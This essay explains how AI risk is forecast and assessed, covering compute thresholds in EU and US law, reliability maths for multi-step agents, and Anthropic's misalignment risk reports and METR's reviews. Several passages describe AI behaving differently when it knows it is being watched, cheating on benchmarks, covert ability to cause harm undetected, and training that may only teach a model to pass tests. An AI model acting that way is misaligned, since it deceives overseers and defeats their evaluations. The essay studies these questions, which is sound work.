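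One commenter objected instead that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from measurement, and that he gave no case in which philosophical reasoning had predicted one better. In the commenter's view, he had shown at most that such changes are hard to predict. Steinhardt replied that he had not meant to rank one outlook above the other, since each has its own strengths. He thought the field's default was about 95% data and 5% philosophy, and he recommended a split closer to half and half. He put himself at 70% data and 30% philosophy, considered the reverse reasonable too, and thought only the extremes were unjustifiable.

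The commenter was right about the missing record, and percentages don't show how to combine the two approaches. They may be useful for different things, though, since reasoning about stronger systems can raise possibilities that current measurements don't suggest. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a system that behaves well while it is weak because people are watching it. No language model could recognize a test then, but recent ones can, and Fable 5.2 cheated far less when its prompt said it was in a benchmark. However, Bostrom didn't predict when such behavior would appear, and the results on Fable 5.2 don't show that it is waiting for a chance to behave differently.

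A more recent case has the same strengths and weaknesses. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The paper argues from what such a system would have to be like. It would pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones. To show how fast AI can improve, the paper cites the board game Go, where programs took about a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

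Go is a favorable example because a program can play itself millions of times and the winner is always clear. This makes the game more like formal proof than like running a company. Driverless cars took years to go from handling ordinary streets to carrying passengers at scale.

Evidence from present models doesn't settle the disagreement about goals either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Both views make sense if the difficult problems arise only with systems that people can no longer supervise well, because present behavior would then be a poor guide to future behavior.

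Forecasters can use arguments of this kind to decide what to look for, and then use measurements to see how close it is. Steinhardt did something like this in his successful forecasts for June 2023, which started from a list of possible improvements.

### A pilot test of a 50-step task

The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the choice of method. For example, a company might run a pilot of 100 trials to learn whether an agent can do a task with 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the results depend on the agent's reliability per step as follows.

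| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Chance of no success in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 61% | almost zero |

An agent at 80% and its successor at 90% will probably both score zero. The company would see no progress between them, although the error rate had halved. It might well conclude that the task is out of reach, even though a further tenfold cut in errors would raise the success rate to 61%.

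Counting steps gives a much more precise estimate of reliability from the same trials. If each run stops at the first mistake, an agent that gets 90% of steps right attempts about ten steps per run, so 100 runs provide about 1,000 steps. That is enough to estimate its reliability as between roughly 88% and 92%. If the company measures the previous agent the same way, it can also estimate the rate of improvement. If the error rate keeps halving with each generation, reliability will reach 99% a little over three generations later.

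A hundred failures in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. If a program can easily check the results, even a 0.5% success rate may be enough, because a thousand runs would almost certainly include a success. For misuse, the chance of at least one success in many runs matters more than the result of a single run.

Measuring steps also has limits. At 90% reliability per step, only one or two runs in a hundred reach step 40, so the later steps are hard to measure. The company can start some runs from a half-finished task, but the agent then works from a clean record instead of its own, which may contain errors that make later ones more likely. Averaging across steps can also hide a step that the agent always fails. If an agent has 99% reliability on 49 steps and always fails the last, its average is 97%, which the formula converts to a 22% success rate. The true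 rate is zero until the agent learns that step or finds a route that avoids it. An agent might find such a route, in which case the company's list of 50 steps was the wrong thing to measure.

The step count also doesn't measure what happens after the agent succeeds. Forecasters can't learn from a pilot with one agent how a thousand copies would interact, whether competitors would adopt the same tool, or who would check the extra output.

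### Laws that use training compute

Some laws are based on a forecast that danger rises with the size of the training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models above 10²⁶. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure as California, according to 机器之心.

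Hooker (2024) criticized this approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, when no released model had reached 10²⁶. None of the policies included a justification for its threshold. Some known harms do grow with model size, such as toxic text and the leaking of private training data, but they already appear far below either threshold. The thresholds therefore depended on a belief that new dangers would emerge at larger scales, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale.

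Hooker also argued that size was becoming a worse guide to ability. For example, Falcon 180B did worse than Llama-3 8B despite having about 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller, because Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion. The usual approximation gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for Falcon and 7 × 10²³ for Llama. Llama still used only about a fifth of the compute, so the example supports Hooker, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. Training compute also doesn't measure whatever a model gains from reasoning for longer when people use it. And if a law sets a compute threshold without specifying exactly which operations count, developers can arrange their training to stay under it.

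Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, at almost no cost, while tests of ability need a finished model. The largest training runs have tended to produce the most capable models, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. They argued that compute should decide only which models get a closer look, and that tests should decide what happens next. The European law partly works this way. A company can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

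False alarms from a first filter matter little, since the closer look will clear them, but the filter shouldn't miss many dangerous models. Evidence now suggests that the higher threshold misses too many. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside the rules.

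The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. A threshold of 10²⁶ might therefore still cover the strongest models but miss those just behind them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Epoch AI's database has no compute figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

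Even Anthropic seems to have expected larger training runs. In March 2025 it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 the company has proposed 10²⁵ operations instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he can't see their figures. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would help for about two years. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 takes about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

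Meanwhile, the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, so a fixed threshold catches more models every year. It also misses a growing number of capable ones. Hooker would replace it with a threshold that moves with each year's models, so that only the top few percent exceed it, and would add an index of several measures of risk. The moving threshold would keep the number of models under scrutiny manageable. But if the worry is a specific ability, such as help with building a weapon, it would move in the wrong direction, rising each year while the compute needed for that ability fell.

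Kaplan goes further than McCandlish. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even with no limits on its research. That would also weaken proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov is less alarmed. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶. A treaty's designers would need to know, rather than guess, how much compute a particular dangerous ability requires with the best current methods.

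### When a finding of low risk expires

Companies also assess danger by testing their models directly. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risk of misalignment combines several claims, the first being that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly that they could not do serious harm without being noticed. Others concern whether the models have harmful tendencies and whether safeguards would stop them.

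METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in the alignment training and the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

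How long a low risk rating remains valid depends on the reason for it. As a rough illustration, the chance of catastrophe can be treated as the product of three numbers: the chance that a model could cause it, the chance that it would try, and the chance that safeguards fail. With values of 1%, 10% and 30%, the result is 0.03%. If a later model has a 90% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the result rises to 2.7%, even with the same tendencies and safeguards. A low rating could still hold after that change if it rests on good evidence about the model's tendencies and the safeguards, but not if it rests on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe.

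This may not take long. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 160 hours, and the best models have a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models reach 160 hours in about seven months. The danger comes sooner than that, because a model can be dangerous before it succeeds half the time. On METR's curve with β set to 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon already completes about a fifth of 160-hour tasks. Harmful projects may be harder than ordinary ones of the same length, since the model also has to avoid detection. However, Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

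A company can also run out of tests that reveal a model's weaknesses. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. But in a progress report dated the same month, METR (2026) noted that agents could already rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks.

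Anthropic's risk ratings have moved in the direction this reasoning predicts. Its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its best tests of that ability no longer distinguished between models.

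One remedy is to say in advance which models a finding covers, as Anthropic did in 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low and would stay low for future models within a stated scope. Such a limit works only if someone can tell when a new model has passed it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead. For example, it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

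New models also arrive faster than reviews. The August report covered models as of July 15, and the METR review appeared on October 20. Meanwhile, Anthropic's released models rose from 169.9 points on its capability index in June (Fable 5) to 179.4 in September (Fable 5.2). At the company's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, that gain would have taken more than eight months.
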